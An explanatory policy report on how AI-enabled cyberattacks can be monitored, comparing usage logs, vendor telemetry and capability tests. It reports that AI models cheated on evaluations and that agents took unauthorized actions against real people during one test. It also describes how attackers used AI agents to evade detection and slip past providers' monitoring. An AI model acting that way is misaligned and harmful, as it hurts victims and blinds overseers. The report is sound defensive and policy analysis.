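# Institutions and data access for monitoring trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks

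## Who sees which part of an AI-assisted attack

An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which an AI model did part of the work, from wording a phishing email to carrying out most of the intrusion. In June 2025 Ukraine's national computer emergency response team documented LAMEHUG, malware that queried a language model during an attack to generate its commands. That September the AI developer Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored, using its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations. AI agents did 80 to 90% of the work. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recount both cases in a study of how to detect such attacks, and write that policymakers still have no empirical basis for assessing the threat.

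AI-assisted attacks are hard to monitor largely because different organizations hold records of different parts of them. The Ukrainian team worked from the victims' side and Anthropic from the attacker's, using traffic on its own service, so neither could easily have found the other's case.

### Four questions

Anyone following the trend wants to know what models can do, how widely attackers use them, how much better an attacker does with AI than without it (uplift), and what harm follows. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a model may pass every hacking test while few criminals use it. Criminals may also write all their phishing emails with AI and steal no more than before, if the model merely replaced a competent human writer.

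The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026), a white paper with contributions from security companies and public bodies, assumes that attackers use AI and puts uplift and effects ahead of frequency. Interpol's contribution similarly draws on police work to argue that AI is often one factor in a larger criminal scheme, and that investigators need to learn how it changed the crime. Yet the white paper's own figure for volume is a frequency, a rise of about 89% in AI-enabled operations during 2025, which it cites from the security company CrowdStrike. That figure does not measure uplift or harm. Frequencies probably turn up first because they are the easiest thing for a data holder to count.

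AI involvement means whether a model was used in an attack, and to what extent. Who was behind the attack is a separate question, and investigators can answer either one without the other.

### One intrusion from prompt to theft

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group wants the customer database of a mid-sized freight company. It buys access to a hosted model (one that runs on the provider's computers) and asks it to summarize who works in the company's accounts department and write a polite email to one of them about an overdue invoice.

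Those requests leave telemetry, which is records that a system automatically produces about its own use, such as prompts, network traffic and processes run. An AI provider's records of what customers asked its hosted models to do are called usage logs. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, though it can exempt customers approved for zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day rule for the company's most capable models. Anthropic's list of models under that rule, *Covered Models*, had six entries by November 2026. If automated systems flag a chat as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

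The waiting period matters because a request for a polite email about an invoice looks like office work, and some misuse shows only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. By default no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers may open flagged ones, and the system logs each time they do.

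If the group had bought the same model through a cloud host, the records would be held elsewhere. One such host is Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from several developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, its own staff may review what its classifiers flag, and it does not share the stored text with the developer. This arrangement is recent, and it is the second change within the year in who holds this kind of record. For every earlier Claude model on Bedrock, the data had stayed inside AWS. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that use of the newly released model required sharing that data with Anthropic.

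Who sees what is changing again for large customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, describes a scheme in which the customer can keep the monitoring records in its own cloud storage, and automated warnings go to the customer's staff without review by Anthropic employees. If the group had stolen a bank's login and worked through the bank's account, the warning would go to the bank, which would decide whether to tell anyone else. Gérôme Billois of the consultancy Wavestone writes in the Paris Peace Forum's paper that most large companies his firm advises hardly monitor AI use in their own systems.

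In the freight company example, the hosted model refuses to write code that would break into the company's remote-access software, so the group turns to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run on their own machines. The group runs it on a rented server, and from then on no AI developer has a record of the group's use. The firm that rents out the server knows the account, the payment details and the volume of traffic, but ordinarily not the prompts. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) says that Anthropic caught the real campaign of September 2025 only because the attackers used Anthropic's platform.

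A freelance researcher found the same flaw in the remote-access software a few weeks earlier and reported it through a bug bounty platform, a service through which companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. The platform has the report and its date, but it cannot tell that a criminal group also knows about the flaw.

A clerk falls for the email and gives up a password, which lets the group in. An endpoint security vendor's software on the company's laptops and servers records which processes start and which files they open. A network security vendor's equipment records the connection to an unfamiliar outside server, the movement from one machine to the next and, on the last night, a large outbound transfer. Commands may arrive faster than a person could type them, which hints at AI use, but neither set of records establishes that a model wrote the exploit.

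Ten weeks later the customer data appears for sale. The company knows what it lost and has its own logs. It hires an incident responder, a firm that reconstructs attacks from the logs, files and infrastructure left behind (incident forensics). The company may also report to a CERT (a computer emergency response team, usually national, that collects incident reports and helps victims) and tell its industry's ISAC (an information sharing and analysis center, through which organisations in one sector exchange threat data). An intelligence agency may have been watching the rented server for its own reasons, but it will not share what it saw with anyone.

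By this time the provider has probably deleted the request for the polite email, because it contained nothing a classifier would flag. That request was the only record that explicitly showed AI involvement, and its retention period ended about six weeks before anyone looked for it.

Real attacks can be more scattered than this. In February 2026, researchers reported that an attacker had used both Claude and OpenAI's models to compromise Mexican government bodies and water utilities, so each developer held only part of the attacker's exchanges with the models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to keep splitting their work across models, vendors and platforms, in which case no single observer could collect enough data to detect attacks reliably.

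### What each holder has, and what gets out

Outsiders see far less than the institutions that hold the data. An AI developer might release aggregate findings without the underlying conversations. For example, Anthropic analysed the attack techniques that people misusing its models ask for, and found that the choice of technique distinguishes the most dangerous users but the product they use to access the model does not. Public agencies mostly issue threat intelligence, which is analysed information about attackers, their tools and their methods. Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026) covers one such report, from the EU agency ENISA. Intelligence services publish even less, and their public warnings give outsiders nothing to count. Euronews' *AI cyber threat 'months, not years' away, intelligence agencies warn* (2026) covers one such warning, which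 Western services issued in June 2026.

| Holder | What it sees | What it cannot see | Who may read the data | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Prompts and responses on models it hosts | Whether the attack succeeded; open-weight models run elsewhere; rivals' models | Automated systems; a few approved reviewers for flagged content (Anthropic) | Case reports and aggregates, when it chooses |
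| Cloud host | Traffic to models it resells; accounts and payments for rented servers | Ordinarily, prompts to a model that the customer runs itself | Its own staff, for flagged traffic (AWS) | Retention rules, some threat reports |
| Network security vendor | Links to attackers' servers, movement between machines, data leaving | Prompts; whether AI produced the behaviour | Its analysts and the customer | Threat reports, totals across customers |
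| Endpoint security vendor | Processes and files on each device | AI use, which happened earlier and elsewhere | Its analysts and the customer | Threat reports, totals across customers |
| Victim | Its own logs, its losses | The attacker's tools and prompts | Its staff, lawyers and insurers; regulators where the law requires | Often nothing |
| Incident responder | The reconstructed attack, leftover malware, at times the attacker's own server | Whatever the attacker erased; other firms' cases | The responder and its client | Anonymised cases, yearly statistics |
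| CERT | Reports from many victims in one country | Incidents nobody reports; prompts | Its staff and chosen partners | Advisories, such as the one on LAMEHUG |
| ISAC | Incidents that members share | Non-members; whatever members withhold | Members | Selected alerts and summaries |
| Bug bounty platform | Vulnerability reports and their dates | Flaws that attackers keep to themselves | The platform, the researcher, the affected company | Rankings; reports that the company agrees to release |
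| Intelligence agency | Attackers' servers and messages, where it has access | Most private companies' records, unless they share or the law compels them | Cleared staff | Warnings, usually without the evidence |

### Two published maps

The Paris Peace Forum groups these organizations into three vantage points: model security, network security and endpoint security. Model developers know what adversaries try to make a model do, but little about whether it led to a break-in. Network vendors can find the attacker's infrastructure but do not observe model queries. Endpoint vendors have the closest view of the damage, but of the three they are the furthest from the prompts. Evidence of AI use is lost in the gaps between these views.

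This is partly because the three communities keep records in different formats, on different time scales and under different legal regimes, and have no agreed way to mark an incident as AI-related. During an intrusion, defenders also have little reason to ask whether AI wrote the malware, because containing the attack is more urgent. The Forum thinks that even fully merging the three sets of records might not show whether AI improved a particular phishing campaign or sped up a particular exploit. It concludes that combining them is valuable because it would reveal how the threat changes over time. That is less obvious than the Forum suggests, because a trend in AI-enabled attacks still has to be built from cases that someone has marked as AI-enabled.

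Wehner (2026), in *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay in the newsletter The Attack Surface, sorts the evidence by kind and asks how long each kind will last. He counts six sources, three of which bear mainly on capability:

- **Capability evaluations** are controlled tests of how well models perform offensive tasks. They give clear numbers that observers can compare over the years. Models master even the hardest tests soon after release, however, and real attacks involve live defenders and messier systems. Wehner expects that researchers can keep devising new ones.
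- **Vulnerability discovery and penetration testing on real systems** show what AI does for defenders, and by extension what it could do for attackers. XBOW, an AI agent that tests websites for weaknesses, reached first place on a bug bounty platform. Companies will go on measuring this, Wehner thinks, but they publish selectively and with commercial motives.
- **Open-source AI hacking tools** are open to anybody's inspection, and criminals use some of them in real attacks. They set a floor, because sophisticated attackers probably have better ones. Their future is uncertain: the maker of one such tool, HexStrike-AI, has already withheld parts of it for fear of helping attackers.

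The other three concern actual use, and Wehner is gloomier about them:

- **Underground monitoring** follows the forums where criminals trade AI tools. It misses the most capable attackers, and the talk may move to private channels.
- **Incident forensics** can turn up malware that calls a model directly or, with luck, much more. The security firm Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and recovered the instructions and project files for the attacker's copy of Claude Code. But many victims never investigate deeply enough to establish AI involvement, and Wehner cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. He expects forensics to become harder as models get better at covering their tracks.
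- **Usage logs** are the clearest and most detailed source of the six. Wehner expects attackers to leave hosted models if open-weight ones become about as cost-effective, if safeguards become too strict to work around, or if most attacks turn out not to need the best models.

These are one analyst's judgements, and he doesn't count the attackers who have already moved to open-weight models, though the Paris Peace Forum reports the same shift. If Wehner is right, evidence of how attackers use models will shrink, while evidence of what the models can do will hold up better. He hopes to make up some of the loss with honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do) designed to attract AI agents.

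### Where the views part

Proposals for monitoring AI-enabled cyberattacks differ mostly in whose data they start with. The most direct approach relies on AI developers' usage logs, which show the attacker's requests in plain words. Those who doubt that attackers will remain visible in these logs prefer to track AI capabilities through tests and public dashboards. Some prefer bug bounty and vulnerability records because they are dated and come from real software. Others would start from the victim's side, with forensics, security vendors' telemetry and honeypots, because an attack has to reach its target whatever model the attacker used.

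Two further proposals concern who should assemble the evidence. One is to pool private data in a shared exchange or index, and the other is for governments and intelligence agencies to collect evidence themselves. CyberScoop reports a concern that US agencies have at times seemed to rely too heavily on AI companies to explain the threat to them, which lends some support to the second proposal.

The choice among these depends first on how much activity open-weight models hide. If they hide most of it, usage logs cover only a small and shrinking part of the problem. The choice also depends on whether companies will share their data without a legal duty, because a voluntary exchange receives only what its members are willing to give. Finally, it depends on coverage, the share of all AI-enabled attacks that a source could in principle record. A source with low but steady coverage can still show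 whether attacks are rising or falling. But if its coverage is shrinking because attackers are moving elsewhere, its count may drop while attacks increase.

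## The case for relying on AI developers' usage logs

AI developers' usage logs are the most direct source for tracking AI-enabled attacks. They show what an attacker asked the model for, how far the attack had got and how much of the work the model did. Investigators without the logs usually have to infer all this from odd timing or unusual code.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, shows the kind of detail available from usage logs. One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer flagged it. A security vendor would have seen a series of new variants and might have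 guessed the reason, but Anthropic could see the workflow that produced them and see that the human operators stepped in mainly to adjust it.

Logs can also show preparations for an attack before anyone is harmed. A group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, used Claude to reverse-engineer the firmware of network appliances, look for flaws, write exploits and test them on copies of the products in a lab. In one month, a single workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the maker). Defenders had nothing to record while this work stayed in the lab.

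The logs are less conclusive about uplift. Anthropic assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth, and its figures for speed are striking. Criminals it links to the ShinyHunters extortion group went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. But the logs don't show the same people doing the same job without AI. Anthropic's expert judgement that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier is plausible, but the logs alone cannot establish it.

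### From a flagged account to a published report

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, an investigation begins with a lead from automated detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners or public sources. An investigator then reads the account's activity to work out what the person was doing and how. In the freight company example, the lead could be the request for break-in code that the model refused. An investigator who followed it up within 30 days would also find the polite email about an invoice.

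Where the evidence allows, the team works out who is behind the activity. Anthropic labels the actors it tracks GTG, for generative threat group, and sometimes it can say little more about them. In the Changsha group, however, it identified two of the operators as undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic then bans the accounts involved and adjusts its classifiers to catch similar behavior. It shares findings with governments, partners or the public when it considers them relevant to others.

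Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it has found, rather than typical misuse. They are therefore good evidence of what attackers can do with a model, but they don't reliably show how often attackers do it.

The process also assumes that the account belongs to the attacker, an assumption that is increasingly unsafe. For a month, one French-speaking hacktivist used only API keys (the credentials that let programs use a hosted model) stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. Anthropic had the prompts throughout, but they were logged under the accounts of the innocent companies that owned the keys.

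### GTG-1002

The best-known case to come out of this process is a September 2025 campaign against about 30 organizations. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November and calls the group behind it GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group ran Claude Code on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The group connected further open-source tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of letting a model operate other software. Claude could therefore run the tools itself instead of suggesting commands for a person to type, as a chatbot would.

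Claude scanned the targets' internet-facing services and chose what to probe next. It exploited a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the internal cloud network behind it. It collected private keys and access tokens there, used them to move from system to system, and compressed tens of thousands of internal records for removal. The human operators set the overall direction and directed the final download.

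A good incident responder could have reconstructed most of these steps from a victim's logs, but only for that victim, and would have struggled to show that a model had chosen the steps. Anthropic could see that one operator was behind the whole campaign.

### The 832 banned accounts

GTG-1002 was an extreme case. For a broader picture, Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, examined 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the cyber rules in its usage policy. Anthropic investigated and banned other accounts in that period, but the researchers chose those with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques.

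They summarized what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that security teams use as a common vocabulary. ATT&CK sorts techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at that point, such as getting in or avoiding detection. The accounts yielded 13,873 observations, which covered 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Most of the accounts had used Claude to prepare tools, and few had used it to move around inside a victim's network:

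| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defenses, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside legitimate processes | 30.3% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the threat the person posed (intent, skill, attempts to avoid detection), up to 35 for how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, but they added them because multiplying would give a zero to somebody who had written working malware but not yet used it. Because the factors are added, the score does not predict whether an attack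 will succeed.

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. People's requests also changed. Account discovery (finding valid user accounts inside a compromised network) rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

The usual signs of a dangerous attacker, such as the number of techniques used, were weak indicators. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Moving between machines inside a network was a better sign. Accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

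The jump from 33% to 56% is hard to interpret because, as the authors concede, better detection may have contributed to it. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the figures they give are shares of a selected sample. A count of bans would also mislead, since it depends on how hard the company looks. The scoring gives a lot of weight to moving through a network, which probably explains part of the link between that activity and high scores. Claude graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and tool use, so an expert who delegates in a few words may look much like a novice.

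The change in what people asked for is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the score, but the change is small. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed mostly the same.

Anthropic gave 11 months of this data to Verizon for its 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, a yearly study of breaches, and added a twelfth month for its own publication. Combining the two sources is promising because Verizon's figures come from the victims' side. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites Verizon's finding that attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The firm reads this as support for Anthropic's findings, which goes a little far, since attackers can exploit more flaws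 without AI. Testing the connection would require matching banned accounts to particular breaches.

### How OpenAI and Google report

Much of OpenAI's published casework in 2026 concerns misuse other than cyberattacks. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers romance scams and covert influence operations, among other things. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the company's October report. Even in propaganda cases, such an investigation can show how little a model contributed. OpenAI judged that much of what one Russian front organization had published was original research by its local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

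OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) analyzes each operation by its actor, behavior and impact. OpenAI can check the impact of propaganda itself. It found the posts on X and saw that hardly anyone had responded. A developer cannot check the impact of an intrusion this way, because the effects occur inside the victim's network, which it cannot see.

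OpenAI has used security companies' published findings to connect prompts with actual intrusions. In one case from October 2025, OpenAI (2025) banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with two hacking groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had described. At least one was registered to an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports a similar overlap between Korean-language accounts whose users wanted help with malware and a phishing campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, which the security company Trellix had documented. Such matches require another company to have published first, and often require a mistake by the attacker, such as reusing an email address.

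Google has more of the relevant sources of data in-house because it runs Gemini, owns Mandiant, which companies hire to investigate breaches, and has its own threat researchers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in May 2026, draws on all three. A later edition, subtitled *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

Google can combine its sources most directly when malware calls Gemini while running. SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026) describes several such families, which requested source code from the model to carry out specific tasks. The malware has to send Gemini a prompt and a credential with each call. An analyst who dissects a sample can often recover both, and Google can in principle search Gemini's logs for them. A match would show when the calls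 began, how often they came and what the model returned. It would also lead to the account behind them, which Google can then disable. An outside analyst with the same sample could read the prompt but would have no logs to search.

Malware analysts can also work in the other direction, using a suspicious series of Gemini prompts to decide what to look for. Without a matching prompt, they have to judge from the code whether AI was involved. Google has also announced the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit.

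Of these publications, only Anthropic's study is a count across hundreds of accounts. Google is better placed to follow a case from the prompt to the victim, but only when the attacker uses Gemini. None of the three companies can see a whole operation if the attacker uses several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) already reported that more and more of the actors the company had disrupted appeared to do so.

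### What the reports leave out

Anthropic's study includes only attackers who used Claude, got caught and left enough detail behind. These conditions probably don't exclude attackers at random. Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

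Mittelsteadt and colleagues, whose study the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) published in May 2026, are more concerned with the quality of what developers do disclose. They object that Anthropic gave no evidence for attributing GTG-1002 to China and never explained how it measured AI's share of the work, which it put at 80 to 90%. It is unclear whether that figure accounts for the human effort of developing the attack method.

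AI's measured share of the work in an attack can depend heavily on whether the count includes preparation. Suppose two people spend a combined 400 hours building a framework and 20 hours supervising agents, which do work that would have taken human hackers 180 hours. AI did 90% of the work if we count only the intrusion (180 of 200 hours), but 30% if we count the whole operation (180 of 600). Cases can't be compared without knowing which method each company used.

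Anthropic's September report has the same weakness in its claim that AI agents performed "nearly all of the work" in one of the ShinyHunters intrusions. Elsewhere, it more usefully sorts the cases by what humans still did. In some, people consulted Claude as an engineering assistant. In others, Claude carried out the intrusion while a person made each targeting decision, and in a few, the agents ran for hours or days with minimal supervision. Anthropic adds that autonomy and harm are separate, and that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

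Mittelsteadt and colleagues also found that the companies tend to name a product, such as Gemini or Claude Code, but leave out the model version, the methods for getting around safeguards and the software that directed the agents. Leaving out the version is a serious problem for tracking trends, because if attacks become more dangerous from one year to the next, readers can't tell whether the models or the attackers have improved.

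The developers' reports also rarely include technical indicators, such as the addresses of attackers' servers, and they differ in how they describe techniques. Some of OpenAI's reports list techniques systematically, while Google's tend to mention them in the course of the narrative.

The September report partly addresses these complaints. It includes indicators for several of the cyber cases and names the model families involved (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), though each family includes several versions of different strength. It also states that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

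The remaining complaint is about timing, since the company decides whether and when to publish a report unless the law requires one. A case that Anthropic disrupted in December 2025 could go unpublished for nine months, until the September report. Anthropic told authorities and industry partners earlier where it thought this appropriate, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that when companies share early with unnamed partners, many other defenders get no timely warning. Some of the delay is reasonable, because a hasty report can tip off an attacker still under investigation, and a full description of how somebody got past the safeguards would help others do the same.

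### The Agent Security Alert Standard

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common format for these reports, which they call the Agent Security Alert Standard. An alert would begin with what NIST, the US standards agency, already recommends for threat bulletins, including the affected platforms, the estimated impact, a severity rating and ways to limit the damage. To this it would add details specific to AI agents:

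- the exact models and checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that the attacker used;
- how the attacker got around the safeguards, which framework directed the agents, and whether the attack used swarms of agents or hijacked other people's;
- the degree of automation, under a definition that all companies share;
- the attacker's techniques and tools, and characteristic chains of behavior;
- file fingerprints, IP addresses and domain names, at low priority.

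The ranking of indicators depends on how easily an attacker can change them. An agent can switch to a new server or rebuild a file almost at once, but changing how it works takes more effort. Static traces are also getting rarer. CrowdStrike found that 79% of the attacks detected in 2025 involved no malware.

Alerts would be public and readable by both people and machines, and companies would send them to those affected. The proposed model for deadlines is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw privately before publishing it. One complication is that attackers' agents may also read the alerts and change tactics.

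A shared definition of automation would make figures like Anthropic's 80 to 90% comparable, and naming the model checkpoints used would help analysts tell whether attacks improved because of better models or better attackers. The proposal does much less to address selective reporting, since even a perfect alert about one operation does not show how many similar operations the company found but did not publish. To show that, companies would also have to disclose how many cases they investigated in a given period and how they chose the ones they describe.

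The proposal is also in some tension with Anthropic's data. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want alerts to focus mainly on techniques because these are hard to change. Yet GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 while using 30 techniques across 13 tactics, a profile that Guru and colleagues also found in dozens of medium-risk accounts. The group differed from those accounts in its scaffolding, the surrounding code and tools that let Claude carry out one stage after another without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has no entry for this, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add such behavior. Techniques may still be the best thing for a defender to search for, but the part of the alert about the scaffolding matters more for judging whether attacks are becoming more autonomous.

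Mittelsteadt and colleagues want an industry body to start work on the standard, because such a body could revise it quickly. Their first choice is the Agentic AI Foundation, which has a large membership and already oversees the Model Context Protocol. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has experience sharing security information, but it has few members, all American. NIST, the international incident-response forum FIRST or another trusted standards body could later take over and give the standard wider authority.

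The scheme would still be voluntary. The industry has sometimes resisted formal schemes for sharing security information, and it is unclear whether companies would embrace this one, adopt it unevenly or ignore it.

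## The case for tracking capability through tests and public dashboards

Usage logs record an attack only after somebody has attempted it, and outsiders learn of it only when the developer chooses to publish. Capability tests can measure what a model is able to do before anyone attempts an attack, and outsiders may not have to wait for the developer to publish the results. An evaluator gives a model a set of hacking tasks, counts how many it completes, and gives the next model the same tasks a month later, so the scores are comparable over time. Other researchers can often reproduce them.

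Tests can also reveal a danger before it causes harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when only selected organizations could use it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic's case reports, by contrast, can come out months after the activity they describe.

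Evaluators can also test open-weight models, which they can download just as an attacker would. Tests also let governments assess capability for themselves. In an expert survey covered by Cybersecurity Dive, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warned that a government without its own benchmarks has to accept capability claims it can't verify.

### The UK AI Security Institute

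AISI runs two kinds of cyber test. One is a suite of 96 narrow, self-contained tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years' experience in security. In each task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness, for example by reverse-engineering a program, and obtaining a hidden string of characters (the flag) proves that it succeeded. Security professionals train on similar puzzles, called capture-the-flag challenges or CTFs. The other kind of test uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where the model has to carry out a sequence of attack steps. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

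AISI's main trend figure comes from the narrow suite. To measure how long the tasks take, AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them and used expert estimates for the rest. For each model, it then works out how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either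 trend predicted, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

These figures depend heavily on how much computing the evaluator pays for. AISI stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) to keep results comparable over the years. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published two months later, found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about two hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, which made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A fixed limit therefore makes progress look slower than it is. Attackers can easily afford more than 2.5 million tokens, since an attempt at a range with 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

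AISI has used the same tests to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the narrow tasks and almost seven months earlier on the ranges. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An attempt at "The Last Ones" cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the closed model it matched there. Tests like these can indicate when open-weight models will be good and cheap enough to draw attackers away from hosted ones, a shift Wehner expects. Usage logs cannot, because they don't show a developer how well other models work.

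### Access to the models

Anyone can run a public benchmark on a public model, but measuring the most a model can do requires special access, because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that can't do it. AISI has this access as a trusted testing partner and tests models with developers' misuse filters switched off. It also gets some models before release through what it calls voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer could presumably end such an arrangement if it disliked the results.

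An evaluator's findings can depend on which version of a model it receives. AISI first tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. An evaluator with only the first version would have published a figure that was already too low.

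AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases the model's overall score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. The result was still useful. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the range "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and completed it once in ten attempts.

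Evaluators also need to see how a model reached its answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked sometimes tried prohibited shortcuts, so AISI staff read transcripts before publishing a score.

Access to powerful models with their filters off carries its own risks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which AI agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI has since begun restricting internet access in its cyber ranges and monitoring tests as they run. These precautions are sensible, but the tighter tests may measure slightly less of what real attackers' agents could do, since those agents can use the whole internet.

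### Epoch AI and Berkeley's Observatory

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks cyber capability without special access to any model. For *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it collected scores on about fifteen cyber benchmarks from leaderboards, published charts and system cards (the documents developers issue with new models). It combined the scores into one index, the Cyber-ECI, which mostly reflects how well models write exploits.

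Such an index is needed because benchmarks soon become too easy, and developers rarely run old models on new ones. However, a model run on both an old and a new benchmark can link the two. Suppose model A scores 40% on an old benchmark and model B scores 95%, while on a newer benchmark B scores 20% and model C scores 60%. A and C were never run on the same benchmark, but B's scores show that the newer one is much harder, so C must be far ahead of A. Statistical methods can estimate the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together. CAISI's method draws on item response theory, a way of scoring exams that rests on this idea. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task.

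Epoch AI found that the version of Mythos Preview given to selected organizations in April was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months). The data are therefore much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend than of how far ahead it was.

The index also helped explain a public disagreement, in which some observers argued that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5. Some of the results they relied on came from the early checkpoint, and several of the benchmarks were too easy for both models to distinguish them. Harder benchmarks released later showed a difference.

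The quality of Epoch AI's figures is limited by what others publish. It had to leave out Mythos Preview's success on "Cooling Tower" because AISI reported the number of completed attempts but not the average number of steps. It also could not confirm the details of a private benchmark run by the security company XBOW. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70% of its 898 real vulnerabilities can be exploited in the required way, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score and reports that its results are not sensitive to this choice.

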